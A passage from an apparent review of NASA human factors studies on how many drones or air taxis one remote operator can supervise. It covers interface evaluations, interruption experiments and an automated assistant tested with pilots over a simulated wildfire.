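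When the researchers asked the delivery experts how many drones one person could manage, the answers ranged from 5 to 20 and averaged about 13. This is much higher than the three aircraft that most of the military drone pilots in the previous experiment had found comfortable, but those pilots had tried the job, while the delivery experts had only looked at slides of it. The fourfold range in the experts' answers suggests that they were guessing.

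The same problem affects the experts' favorable workload ratings. Their median rating was 6 on a seven-point scale, both for having enough time to respond and for having a low enough workload. Smith and colleagues point out that the experts went through the scenarios at a leisurely pace and saw the correct actions without having to choose them. The slides did not change while the experts thought, so the walkthrough could not have revealed overload even if nine drones were too many.

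The study was better suited to finding gaps in the design. The lowest median rating, 5 out of 7, was for whether the necessary information was available. Smith and colleagues suggest that watching the scenarios may even have helped the experts notice what was missing, because they didn't have to concentrate on flying. The team used some of the findings to design the displays for its next study.

### Rerouting by spoken command

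*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a package delivery simulation in which pilots had to reroute several drones at once when unplanned closures occurred. The researchers varied how many drones a closure affected, whether pilots had automated help with rerouting, and whether terrain got in the way.

The pilots took part from outside the laboratory and could not touch the ground control station, so they told a researcher at Ames what to do and the researcher worked the controls. In their planning slides, Shively and Sadler called this person a "meat servo", after the servo motors that carry out a machine's commands.

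The slides also describe the team's original plan for the test. Each participant would face high and low workload, both with manual control and with software that recommended a response. The closure would come 8, 10, 12 or 14 minutes into a trial, so participants could not learn when to expect it. It would appear instantly or after a short warning.

With automated support, the pilots responded faster, chose more efficient detours and reported significantly lower workload than when they planned the new routes manually. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects. The pilots were "overwhelmingly capable" of keeping the drones out of the closed airspace in every condition, so automation made no significant difference to that.

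Automation made the job easier without making the pilots more successful, probably because avoiding a closure is a pass-or-fail result and the pilots had enough time to pass with or without it. A pilot who works hard for a minute and a pilot who accepts a good suggestion in ten seconds both succeed, but the first has much less attention to spare for the rest of the fleet. To plan a route manually, the pilot has to look at the map, work out a path around the closure, check it for obstacles and turn it into commands, then repeat the process for the next drone. Software can do most of this in advance and leave the pilot to judge the result.

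An older Ames simulation with military drones, which Shively and Sadler summarize, fits this explanation. Operators using individual controls needed six steps to attack a target, including arming a laser, sending coordinates and arming a missile. With a "play", a single command that starts a whole sequence of actions, they needed only two. Operators using plays reacted faster and reported lower workload. They also did better on a secondary task, which is direct evidence that they had more attention to spare. The delivery study's workload ratings also suggest this, but a secondary task would have provided stronger evidence.

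Lower workload would matter more in a larger fleet. If rerouting a drone took 40 seconds manually and 10 seconds by approving an automated suggestion, rerouting four drones would take 160 seconds manually or 40 with suggestions, and both might be fast enough. Rerouting twelve would take eight minutes manually or two with suggestions. Because the pilots nearly always succeeded, the experiment did not show when manual rerouting becomes too slow. Finding that limit would have required more affected drones or less warning.

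Giving commands by voice makes the comparison harder to interpret. Before the study, Shively and Sadler expected workload to be very high simply because participants had to pass instructions through another person. This burden was probably greater without automation, because describing a new path aloud takes longer than asking someone to accept a suggested one. The method may therefore have exaggerated the advantage of automation in response time and workload. Pilots describing a route aloud might also choose a simple, wide detour because it takes fewer words, which would make manual routes look less efficient than they would be with a mouse.

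Sadler and colleagues conclude that the method was effective for collecting data during the pandemic, and the pilots said the displays gave them enough information to respond promptly. Both points support using the method to test displays and procedures. But none of the pilots worked the controls directly, so the results don't distinguish the effort of rerouting drones from the effort of explaining what to do. The finding that automation helped is believable because it has a clear mechanism and agrees with the earlier simulation, but the amount of help could be quite different for an operator using a mouse.

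The finding that pilots avoided nearly all closures may be more reliable. They managed this even though speaking made the job slower, so operators with direct control should have at least as much time. But the researcher at the controls was presumably experienced with the software and less likely than a new operator to press the wrong button.

The quality of the automation's suggestions also matters. Shively and Sadler noted in advance that software might not always offer the best route, perhaps because the operator had information that the system lacked. They asked whether the automation would have to fail, or make poor suggestions, before they could properly measure trust in it. A fast response is useful only if the operator would also catch a bad suggestion, and operators in one of the combat drone studies sometimes missed them.

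### Why terrain and scheduling added work

Terrain conflicts made rerouting slower because pilots often had to send several uploads of new instructions to the same drone. One upload was usually enough when they only had to move a drone sideways around a closure. A detour around a closure may lead toward a hill, and the drone then needs a new altitude as well as a new path. Under UTM, it also has to stay within 400 feet of the ground, so it can't climb far above every obstacle.

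Each extra upload lengthens the service time for one drone and keeps the others waiting. It also gives the pilot another chance to lose track of which instructions have gone to which drone. The spoken commands probably exaggerated this burden too, since every upload needed another exchange with the researcher. Even so, the number of affected drones is an incomplete measure of the work, because two drones near a hill may need four uploads, as many as four drones over flat ground.

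The experts in the walkthrough had asked for terrain data and control over altitude. The simulation suggests why both would help, but also that showing a pilot the terrain would not be enough. A tool that proposed a complete route with safe altitudes could save the pilot from correcting the same drone repeatedly.

Operators can also have trouble with plans before takeoff. The walkthrough avoided this by assuming that a service supplier managed preprogrammed routes. In the 2025 simulation Braun describes, eleven people each supervised six drones dropping supplies after a hurricane. The routes were planned in advance, but the participants had to choose destinations, schedule the flights and submit them to UTM, which rejected plans that came too close together. They also had to avoid unexpected hazards and deal with a loss of GPS.

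Participants found it difficult to space out their submissions. One complained about "just adding minutes" to a plan without knowing which route would work best. Braun compares a typical participant, who completed 83 percent of the tasks, with an outlier who completed 55 percent. Scheduling may not explain the whole gap. But software is good at this kind of calculation, and Braun suggests that automation could recommend a launch time. As with the closures, the operator would still decide, but wouldn't have to search for a time that fits everyone else's plans.

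### An interface for 100 drones

Ames also studied whether the displays could support a much larger fleet. In March 2021, human factors specialist Scott Scheff presented the results of a cognitive task analysis, a structured way to find out what people pay attention to and how they make decisions. Scheff's *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* (2021) covers interviews with aviation experts whose jobs were similar to a future drone operator's. Unlike the experts in the walkthrough, they used the interface in two simulations before answering questions about it.

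The interface had a map in the center that showed the drones as moving icons, along with their planned routes. A panel on the left listed missions, recently viewed drones, and events and alerts. A panel on the right had flight data for each drone, a chat window and checklists. In the first simulation, each expert supervised 12 delivery drones over downtown San Diego and dealt with a closure that affected the drones in two phases. In the second, the fleet grew to 100 drones in the same airspace, and two developed faults.

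The experts were confident that they could handle the problems in both simulations. They did not feel they needed extra support or had to hand any drones to a colleague, as long as the drones were highly automated.

With 12 drones, the operators used the map to follow where each one was and how far its delivery had progressed. With 100, they stopped trying to keep track of every drone. They paid attention mainly to the ones with problems and relied more on the side panels.

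The change to managing exceptions is probably the most useful finding. It removes most of the monitoring work, because a drone that is flying normally needs almost no attention. It also makes the operator depend on the software to detect when a drone is not flying normally. The military drone pilots were slow to deal with tasks that had no alert, and an operator with 100 drones is even less likely to notice a problem that the software misses. The operator may also know very little at first about where the faulty drone was going or what is around it, and will need time to find out.

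The analysis does not show that one person can safely supervise 100 drones. The experts' confidence is only their judgment of their own ability. The two simulations also differed in more than fleet size. The smaller fleet faced a closure, which can affect many drones, while only two drones in the larger fleet had faults. An operator who sees the right alerts might handle two faulty drones among 100 about as easily as two among 12.

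A closure would be a harder test of the larger fleet. In the walkthrough, it affected four of nine drones. The same proportion of 100 would be about 44. Approving their new routes one by one would take 11 minutes even at 15 seconds each, more than half of a 20-minute delivery flight. An operator at that scale would need a way to redirect many drones with one command. NASA later listed "fleet-wide plays" among the tools planned for fleet managers. These are for events that change the plans of multiple vehicles, and they include an order for all of them to land in an airspace emergency.

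## How well can one person watch two, four or ten aircraft at once?

An operator who manages by exception has to notice which aircraft needs attention, and when. Researchers at Langley studied how well people can do this, using small drones as stand-ins for air taxis. Their evidence is weaker for larger numbers of aircraft. Trained operators flew one drone each in simulated and real flights, and a researcher then controlled two aircraft at once. For more than two, the evidence is mostly operators' opinions, first on simulations with several aircraft and then on still pictures of a display with ten.

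### Small drones in place of air taxis

*MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) explains why Langley used small drones. They are the most mature of the new kinds of aircraft, and researchers can test the limits of an operation with them without much risk to people or property. An air taxi's remote operator would also need much of the same basic information as a drone's operator, such as the aircraft's position, altitude, battery charge and radio link.

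However, the drones flew much less demanding missions than an air taxi would, since an air taxi would fly faster and farther and carry passengers. Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues report in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program* that the drones in the 2023 flights had to stay between 175 and 380 feet and be able to land within two minutes. The planners divided the two minutes into a 30-second buffer, 43 seconds of cruising at 30 knots and 47 seconds of descent, which kept each drone within about 2,200 feet of a landing site.

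The operators worked indoors at a center called ROAM (Remote Operations for Autonomous Missions). Buck (2024), in *Concept, Design, & Implementation of a Remote Vehicle Operations Center*, describes six linked workstations that can each serve different roles, and a wall of video screens at the front. The room receives radar data, weather sensor data, voice communications, and video from cameras at the practice landing sites. Buck lists eight uses of the center between fall 2021 and late summer 2023, most of them simulations or flights for the High Density Vertiplex project.

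In the earlier flights, a safety pilot stood outdoors and kept the drone in sight. The operator in ROAM gave the commands, but the safety pilot was in charge of the flight and could take over at any moment. This protected the drone from the operator's mistakes, and it also meant that operators never had the full responsibility of an air taxi's remote operator.

When Langley began flying drones beyond anyone's sight in 2023, the remote operator had to become the pilot in command. Revesz and colleagues list 14 activities that the operator had to perform competently, including setting how the drone would respond to a lost link, watching the traffic, handling emergencies and coordinating the crew. Candidates spent two days in a simulator and a third day on test scenarios. Only five people met the criteria to take the course.

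Even with one operator per drone, ROAM needed several people for each aircraft. A radar operator supervised the ground-based surveillance, an airspace surveillance monitor helped watch for other aircraft, and a range safety officer monitored the safety of the whole mission. A company that copied this arrangement would save little labor by giving the operator a second aircraft unless it also automated the other jobs or shared them among many flights.

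### The MPATH ground control station

In a 2019 Langley study, each participant managed one drone using a standard open-source ground control program and a separate traffic display. Participants found it hard to combine the information and wanted to know more about what the automation was doing. Langley then developed MPATH, its own ground control station for research.

The developers started with QGroundControl, a widely used program that Langley's operators already knew. They crowdsourced the new design and software through 45 online challenges with 96 participants. Most of the screen is a map, and panels on the right show the drone's status and flight data. Operators can move, collapse or remove the panels. The developers wanted to keep related information close together so that an operator would not have to search the whole screen to answer one question.

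MPATH also records where each item appears on the screen and what the operator clicks. Researchers can combine this with eye-tracking data to work out whether an operator was looking at, for example, a drone's icon or its altitude.

Two automated safety systems on board the aircraft can send information to MPATH:

- ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems) reroutes a drone around other aircraft and areas it must not enter. MPATH can draw colored wedges around the drone's icon to show which directions are safe, along with the new flight path.
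- Safe2Ditch handles emergency landings. It selects a site from a list that the crew prepared earlier, reroutes the drone there and lands it. MPATH can show the sites on the map and list the current top three.

ICAROUS and Safe2Ditch can both change a drone's path while the operator remains accountable for the flight. The developers wanted MPATH to provide automation transparency, letting the operator see what the software is doing and what it is set to do next. In the first usability studies, though, Langley's aircraft configuration prevented ICAROUS and Safe2Ditch from sending their data to the ground, so operators could make only limited use of the new displays.

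### Problems with a single aircraft

Politowicz and colleagues drew the participants in both usability studies from Langley's own operators. In the first study, six operators each completed 17 simulated flights over a month. In the second, seven operators flew real drones over five months, with a safety pilot in the field.

Each operator handled one aircraft at a time. They loaded a flight plan, launched the aircraft, monitored its automated flight and landed it. In some flights, they watched ICAROUS steer the aircraft around traffic or a closed area. In others, they used Safe2Ditch to start an emergency landing and monitored the landing. They also had to coordinate departure times and follow simulated traffic on another screen.

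At the end, the operators filled in a questionnaire about MPATH, rating 18 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rated its usability and interface highly and the quality of its information slightly lower. Two statements scored below the midpoint on average, one that on-screen messages were clear and the other that error messages explained how to fix problems. Some of the high ratings may reflect familiarity, since several operators said MPATH felt like QGroundControl. Because there were so few participants, Politowicz and colleagues used the scores as indications of where to look for problems.

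Operators said they usually saw several nuisance alerts during a flight, and that a banner for a non-critical error could distract them. Politowicz and colleagues warn that such alerts can cause alarm fatigue, in which people get so used to dismissing unimportant alerts that they also dismiss an important one without reading it. The researchers suggest letting operators mute a particular message for the rest of a flight, but operators would then need a quick way to unmute it.

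One comment described a lost link to the ground control station that the operator did not notice until after the flight. Another came from someone who noticed a lost link and then learned that this was normal. The second may help explain the first, because operators have little reason to keep checking a link that often drops out harmlessly, and will probably be slow to notice when the loss matters.

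Operators also had trouble following the automation. When a drone steered around traffic, they could not tell where it would fly. During an emergency landing, they could not tell which site Safe2Ditch had chosen, and they had to compare latitudes and longitudes to match the listed sites with places on the map. Much of this trouble was probably due to the missing data. The comments show how much operators need such information, but are not a fair test of the displays Langley had designed to provide it.

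Changing a flight plan in the air also hid the active flight while the operator worked on the change. Traffic information was spread across several tools, and operators were unsure which one to trust as a result. Operators also wanted a command that would send the drone home in less than five seconds.

These problems all occurred with one aircraft, and most would get worse with more. If each flight produces three needless alerts, an operator with four aircraft must dismiss 12. An operator who misses a lost link on the only aircraft in view is even more likely to miss one on an aircraft the display is not showing in detail.

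### One real aircraft and one simulated

Later in its work with this early version of MPATH, Langley had one person control two aircraft at once, a real drone in the field and a simulated one. Politowicz and colleagues describe this 2022 exercise as a flight assessment and keep it separate from the usability studies. The operator and flight crew were researchers rather than recruited participants, and they collected lessons over several weeks. This was a sensible way to find design faults, but it cannot show how well other operators would manage two aircraft.

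The automation also did less than a commercial operator would expect. The simulated aircraft had ICAROUS and Safe2Ditch, but the team did not let either system take control, and the real aircraft had neither. MPATH did not yet have any features designed for handling several aircraft, so the researchers were mostly testing what QGroundControl already offered. They regarded the results as a baseline for later versions.

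Most of the trouble came from switching between the aircraft. As in the Ames experiment with up to five military drones, the operator had one aircraft in focus at a time. Pop-up alerts interrupted the switch, and the operator wanted to know more about the aircraft out of focus. The researchers asked for one-click switching and a way to give each aircraft its own label or icon.

They also wanted a shared electronic checklist. While the operator flies one aircraft, a crew may be inspecting another before takeoff, and without a shared list the operator has to remember how far the crew has got or keep asking. A checklist that updates as the crew completes each item would show the operator when the next aircraft is ready.

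The most dangerous possibility was sending a command to the wrong aircraft. For example, an operator could see a low battery on drone A and order an emergency landing while the ground control station still had drone B selected. Drone B would land unnecessarily while A kept draining its battery, and the operator might not discover the mistake until A failed to descend. Politowicz and colleagues recommend making the selected aircraft stand out and requiring the operator to confirm the selection before giving any command.

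Requiring confirmation might not solve the problem. MPATH already made operators drag a slider to confirm an action, and Politowicz and colleagues warn that people can learn to do this automatically as soon as the slider appears. A person who confirms by reflex will not catch the wrong selection. The extra step also delays emergency commands, which need to be fast. A confirmation that prominently names the aircraft might help, since the operator would at least see the name just before acting.

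A prototype 3D display was more successful. It showed both aircraft and their routes in a detailed model of the surroundings, and the operator found it very useful for judging their relative positions and altitudes. An ordinary map shows altitude only as a number, which an operator has to combine with the map position to picture where each aircraft is. Politowicz and colleagues suggest that a side view of the flight path, terrain and obstacles could also make this easier.

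### From four aircraft to ten

Langley later funded a new design for a ground control station that could handle several aircraft. According to Florida Institute of Technology's profile of Meredith Carroll, a professor who worked on the design, the researchers first studied the needs of Langley's operators, then designed and revised displays, built prototypes and evaluated them.

The Langley and Florida researchers presented their findings in January 2026 at the SciTech Forum, an aerospace conference in Orlando. Aerospace America's *Autonomous aircraft ops may be limited by number of human operators* (2026) covered the presentation on January 23. Operators monitored several aircraft in simulations and gave continuous feedback, including on how the screens should present information. The researchers also showed them still mockups of a display with as many as ten aircraft.

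Aerospace America does not give the number of participants. The number was probably small if they all came from Langley, where the earlier studies had six and seven operators. The findings it quotes are opinions and design judgments, and include no measurements of missed events or response times.

When the operators saw the ten-aircraft version, they worried about the amount of information and thought that monitoring so many aircraft would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the ground control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

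The reason may be the time it takes to check each aircraft in turn. At ten seconds per aircraft, a full round takes 40 seconds with four aircraft and 100 seconds with ten. An air taxi flying at 120 knots would travel about 1.3 nautical miles in 40 seconds and 3.3 in 100. With a large enough fleet, checking in turn is too slow to catch urgent problems, and the operator has to rely on software to point them out, as the experts in Scheff's 100-drone simulation did.

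The operators also had doubts about monitoring fewer than ten aircraft. They consistently said that they would not be able to monitor multiple aircraft at once, and would need automation to handle routine work so that they could deal with emergencies. They could focus on only one issue at a time. It is therefore hard to read the paper as an endorsement of four aircraft, even with a familiar display.

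Virginia Stouffer, president of the consultancy Transformational Technologies, attended the presentation and told Aerospace America that the researchers "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". She considered this the first practical indication of what the ratio should be, and she praised the researchers for recognizing that safety places limits on automation.

The findings that the magazine quotes do not establish a limit of four. The researchers compared four aircraft with ten and did not examine five to nine. The ten aircraft appeared in still pictures, and nobody tried to supervise them. If ten aircraft need a new interface, the next step is to design and test one. Stouffer may have heard stronger statements at the conference than the magazine quotes. Her reading is still a useful warning to companies that might add aircraft to an existing display and assume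 that the operator will cope.

Politowicz, one of the paper's co-authors, was more cautious, telling the magazine that the number of aircraft one person can safely monitor had turned out to be a much harder question than the team expected, because results from one kind of operation do not necessarily apply to another. Politowicz said it depends on the task: "What are you asking the operator to do?" Someone who must always know every aircraft's position and altitude will reach a limit sooner than someone who only has to respond to alerts.

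NASA's working group with industry has also moved away from seeking a single number. Commercial UAV News reports that the group was called the m:N Working Group and initially focused on the ratio of operators to aircraft. It is now called the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group.

### What interruptions do to awareness

Operators must keep track of their aircraft while something else demands their attention. A Langley experiment called DRACO (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation) studied this. When Chancey and Politowicz presented the plan in October 2024, they had tested eight of the 30 people they wanted.

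The participants were either pilots with at least a private license or drone operators with an FAA certificate and flying experience. They watched recordings of two or four highly automated air taxis on the MPATH display. They had to follow the situation closely enough to be ready to act, although they could not control the aircraft.

A memory task occasionally interrupted the participants. A shape appeared in one position after another, and they had to decide whether each position matched the one three steps earlier. If the positions were top left, center, bottom right and top left, the fourth would be a match. The task requires remembering the last three positions and updating them whenever a new one appears, which makes it hard to keep thinking about where the aircraft were.

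In real operations, the interruption might be a radio call, a text message or a fault on one of the aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz chose an artificial task so that the results would not depend on one particular use. The task also puts a steady load on memory, while radio calls vary in difficulty.

They described the amount of interruption in terms of utilization:

**utilization = time on interruptions / (time on interruptions + time monitoring the aircraft)**

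If interruptions take three minutes of a ten-minute recording, utilization is 3 / (3 + 7), or 30 percent. Chancey and Politowicz cite the same 70 percent threshold as the research on combat drones, but utilization means something slightly different here. The simple capacity estimates counted an operator who was only monitoring as having time to spare. In DRACO, monitoring is the main job, and utilization is the share of time that interruptions take the operator away from it.

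The same utilization can come from different arrangements of interruptions. Three minutes could be six interruptions of 30 seconds or two of 90 seconds, with quite different effects on memory. The researchers therefore combined high and low rates of interruption with short and long interruptions, which gave four patterns, and added a fifth with no interruptions. Each participant would see all five patterns with two aircraft and again with four, so the researchers could compare each participant across conditions.

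The hypotheses concerned the three parts of situation awareness:

| Change | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer interruptions | Worse | Worse | No prediction |
| More frequent interruptions | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Four aircraft instead of two | Worse | Worse | No prediction |

There were two reasons to expect harm from longer interruptions. First, people's memory of the aircraft fades while they concentrate on something else. Second, people are prone to change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed. In laboratory experiments, people miss changes that happen during a blink, a blank screen or an eye movement. Pilots have missed changes in the light that shows an aircraft's flight mode. An operator returning from an interruption could miss that an air taxi has turned or begun to descend.

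Chancey and Politowicz expected a good mental model, meaning an understanding of how a system works and what it is likely to do next, to offer some protection. An operator who knows how air taxis approach a landing site can make a good guess about where one has gone during a short absence. To measure this understanding, the researchers asked participants how closely concepts were related, turned the answers into networks, and scored the similarity between networks from 0 to 1.

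More frequent interruptions should do harm by adding to the operator's workload. But the researchers left open whether a few interruptions would be worse than none. People also lose awareness when they have too little to do, so an occasional task might help someone watching two uneventful flights.

Earlier experiments give the hypotheses mixed support. In several experiments with students, interruptions led to less accurate awareness or fewer detected changes. The experiment most like DRACO, by Gartenberg and colleagues, used videos of up to three vehicles and interrupted half the students. The interrupted students understood the situation significantly less well, but the interruptions had no significant effect on their perception of basic details. This fits the prediction about comprehension better than the one about perception. In a 2004 experiment by Cummings, experts who concentrated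 more on a chat window performed worse, but their answers to awareness questions were not significantly less accurate. Overlooking aircraft details may therefore be only part of the problem, and a test of awareness may not capture all of it.

DRACO tested awareness with SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method, and asked participants how confident they were in each answer. The confidence ratings are useful because operators who have lost track of an aircraft have no reason to check the display unless they realize it. The researchers also recorded eye movements and collected ratings of workload and awareness, which would let them compare how aware participants felt with how much they knew.

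Chancey and Politowicz planned to finish testing in November 2024, analyze the main data by January 2025 and begin submitting papers in March. They do not appear to have published results as of December 2026. DRACO therefore provides a well-developed method but no evidence yet on how much awareness operators lose.

The researchers calculated that 25 participants would give them about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent difference in situation awareness, which is a fairly large effect. They raised the target to 30, partly to allow for absences and technical problems. The study could easily miss a smaller loss, so a result that was not statistically significant would not prove interruptions harmless.

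The most useful result for designers would be whether long or frequent interruptions harm performance more. If long ones do, a ground control station could divide a long task into parts and return the operator to the aircraft between them. If frequent ones do, it could hold routine messages and deliver them together. Urgent messages would have to get through in either case.

The comparison between two and four aircraft is harder to interpret. When the researchers ask for the location of every aircraft, a person watching four has twice as much to remember as a person watching two, so more wrong answers might reflect only the limits of memory. It would be more worrying if participants misunderstood which aircraft were likely to run into problems.

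The experiment also could not establish how many aircraft one person can safely supervise. Its two- and four-aircraft conditions fall on either side of the three aircraft that Wisk proposed for one supervisor and later tested in simulation with NASA (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). But DRACO's participants only watched recordings. They did not have to choose a response, send a command to the correct aircraft or deal with the consequences of a mistake. An experiment with live simulated aircraft could measure whether a drop in awareness after an interruption also leads to slow or wrong decisions.

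Langley's researchers have also looked for ways to reduce change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed. NASA lists a 2023 paper by Houston, Chancey and colleagues on the Intelligent Change Detection System, which uses machine learning to address this problem in remote operations. Software of this kind could help an operator see what had changed during a radio call, as long as it did not add to the nuisance alerts that operators were already dismissing.

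## Do automated assistants reduce the operator's load?

Operators in the Ames and Langley studies wanted software to handle routine monitoring and offer ready-made responses when something went wrong. Ames built such an assistant and tested it with pilots supervising four simulated drones over a wildfire. The pilots rated their workload about the same with the assistant as without it, but they liked it, and it helped them deal with problems that most of them otherwise missed.

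### Plays, reasons and working agreements

Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, describes problems that tend to arise when automation is simply placed between a person and the system they are responsible for. The automation works well until it meets a situation outside its limits, and it gives little sign of what it is doing. People trust it too much or too little, and they struggle to take over when it fails because they have stopped doing the work themselves.

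The Ames design adds an assistant, a software layer that carries information both ways between the operator and the automation. The operator can ask why the automation chose option A, how confident it is, and how close option B came. The operator can also supply facts the automation lacks, such as that a possible diversion airport has poor emergency medical services. In Shively and Sadler's version, the assistant also checks the automation for risks to the current plan. It follows etiquette rules that depend on context, such as how much time the operator has.

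The operator gives orders through plays, which are named plans that each start with a single command. Each play specifies which steps the automation carries out and which the operator does. Shively and Sadler describe a 2009 flight demonstration in California that used plays to direct a real uncrewed helicopter, a ground rover and two simulated aircraft. They report lower workload but give no figures.

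How much of a play the automation carries out by itself depends on the working agreement. For example, one of four drones mapping a fire might develop a fault and start drawing twice the normal current. This would cut its remaining flight time from 20 minutes to ten, too little for the 15 minutes left on its route. The flight home takes four minutes, so the pilot would have about six minutes to act.

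The assistant warns the pilot that the risk to the mission is rising and gives the reason when asked. Ideally, it would also report its confidence, because a bad sensor could produce the same reading. The pilot calls a play named "Return to Base", and the automation flies the failing drone home. A second play, "Reconfigure Asset", adds the unfinished part of that drone's route to another drone's route.

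This sequence leaves the decision with the pilot. Under other agreements, the drone would turn for home after perhaps 20 seconds unless the pilot objected, or it would turn immediately and the pilot would find out afterwards. The steps of the play stay the same, and only the pilot's share of them changes. Shively sees this as a path to full autonomy, since designers can reduce the human share as the automation improves and people come to trust it.

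Agreements could also differ between plays. Sending a healthy drone home by mistake wastes a trip, but an unnecessary emergency landing near a fire crew could hurt someone. It would be reasonable to let software order a return home without approval, but not an emergency landing.

### The first tests, with airliners

Ames first tried these ideas in research on whether one pilot could fly an airliner with help from the ground. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested the teaming features with only six participants. Each followed about 30 aircraft from a ground station, with and without the features, and found alternative airports for those in trouble.

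Software ranked the airports in both versions, but the teaming version also showed the reasons for the ranking and let participants change the weight of each factor, such as distance or weather. Shively recounts that pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading, so the team replaced them with plain-English descriptions. One participant admitted skipping the paper checklist when busy, which did not happen with plays.

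The participants agreed strongly that the new features reduced their workload, rating that statement 8.33 out of 9 on average. Their ratings of the workload itself fell from 2.3 to 1.7, but the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). When Ames later put similar tools in a cockpit simulator, twelve airline pilots preferred having them but rated workload, awareness and trust about the same with and without them.

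### Four drones over a wildfire

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) reports the main NASA test of an automated assistant for supervising several drones. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones that were mapping the spread of a fire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to stop it. Most were also experienced pilots of crewed aircraft, but they averaged only 115 hours with uncrewed ones.

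Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, a single drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast. In the other, a weather inversion cut visibility for all four drones. The order of the assisted and unassisted trials varied between pilots.

The assistant displayed mission risk as a number from 0 to 100, with a small graph of the last four minutes. Mission risk covered injuries, loss of a drone, failure to finish in time and excessive workload. Several times per trial, a chat message gave the new score and the direction of change. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the play library. The pilot could then carry it out, change it or ignore it.

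NASA said in 2022 that the lab's original aim was for diagnostic software to detect a worsening trend before it triggered an alert. The researchers scripted the messages and scores in the wildfire simulation, so it tested how pilots respond to such warnings, but not whether software can produce them reliably.

| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (weighted NASA-TLX) | 20.9 | 22.4 |
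| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Trust in the automation (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to first play, battery fault | 43 s (5 pilots timed) | 78 s (2 pilots) |
| Average time to first play, weather | 34 s (10 pilots) | 67 s (5 pilots) |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no statistically significant differences in workload, awareness, trust or objective performance, and describe the study as a way to try out measures for later research. But the counts of pilots who acted suggest that the assistant made a difference. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't have it. If the assistant had no effect, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be 1 in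 128. For the weather, where five pilots differed, all in the same direction, the chance would be 1 in 16, which is weaker evidence.

Most pilots without the assistant did not notice the battery fault. Some of them had probably dealt with the same kind of fault earlier that day, because the pilots who began with the assistant flew without it in the afternoon. The response times understate the assistant's benefit because they exclude pilots who never responded.

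### Why workload stayed the same

The assistant had little workload to reduce. Even without it, pilots' average ratings for time pressure and frustration were below 2 on a seven-point scale. The weather trials, which the researchers had meant to be harder, produced about the same workload as the battery trials.

With the assistant, all ten pilots sent the failing drone home or took some other action, and all ten then called a second play. Without it, one pilot called both plays, one called only the first, and eight called neither. The assistant therefore led pilots to do more of the job without reporting more effort. Workload scores alone would not show this, because pilots who miss a problem do no work to solve it.

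Pilots had the plays, the part of the system most likely to save effort, in both conditions, so the experiment tested only the warnings, explanations and recommendations. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, by contrast, automated rerouting took over work that pilots otherwise had to do themselves, and their workload ratings fell significantly.

The awareness scores have a similar weakness because they came from a questionnaire in which pilots rated their own attention and understanding. A pilot who missed a failing battery would not know to give a lower rating. Individual scores also ranged from 15 to 41, so a small effect would have been hard to detect among ten people. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that the assistant might have raised awareness by drawing attention to risks, but also lowered it by relieving pilots of the need to follow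 battery levels and visibility. Pausing the simulation to ask pilots which drone had the least battery left would have been a better test.

When they had the assistant, the pilots agreed more strongly that the ground control station gave them enough situation awareness to deal with unplanned events (4.7 versus 4.0 on a five-point scale, p = 0.045). This was the only significant result among four questions on awareness, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. All ten pilots said they had enough information with the assistant, while three wanted more when working without it. Nine strongly agreed that the assistant was useful.

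The experiment does not show which part of the assistant helped. Without the assistant, pilots had to spot the fault themselves from battery information on a timeline. A plain low-battery alarm might have prompted most of them to act, even without a risk score, explanation or recommendation. The delays on tasks without alerts in the earlier Ames experiment with military drones also suggest that an alarm alone could help. A third condition with only an alarm would show how much the rest of the assistant adds.

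### Six drones after a hurricane

In its hurricane relief simulation, Ames reused a chat assistant from earlier work. Pilots in the simulation had trouble spacing out the flight plans they submitted to UTM. Braun presented the study in June 2025, and NASA does not appear to have published a full paper on it.

NASA describes what appears to be the same simulation, completed that March. Pilots flew three 30-minute sessions while other drones followed scripted search-and-rescue and levee-inspection flights in the background. NASA reports 12 pilots and Braun 11, so the analysis may leave one out. The researchers collected data on workload, performance and usability, but Braun's slides include no workload results and no comparison with and without the assistant, so they cannot show whether it helped.

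The results are more informative about the extra work created by adding another tool, in this case the one for UTM. For each flight, the pilot had to select a destination, submit the plan to UTM, activate the operation and launch the drone. Sending out six drones therefore took at least 24 actions, on top of the pilot's other duties.

Rejected plans added to the pilots' work, because UTM required drones on the same path to be a minute apart. If a pilot requested the same launch time for all six drones and moved each rejected plan back a minute at a time, the second drone's plan would be rejected once, the third's twice, and so on up to five times for the sixth, making 15 rejections in total. The pilots may have found quicker methods, but one still asked for automation to plan efficient departures and arrivals.

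If software suggested the launch times, as Braun proposes, a single play could submit the plans and launch all six drones in order. That would probably help more than a chat message explaining why UTM rejected a plan. NASA intends to follow the simulation with hurricane relief flight tests in 2027.

### How an assistant can add work

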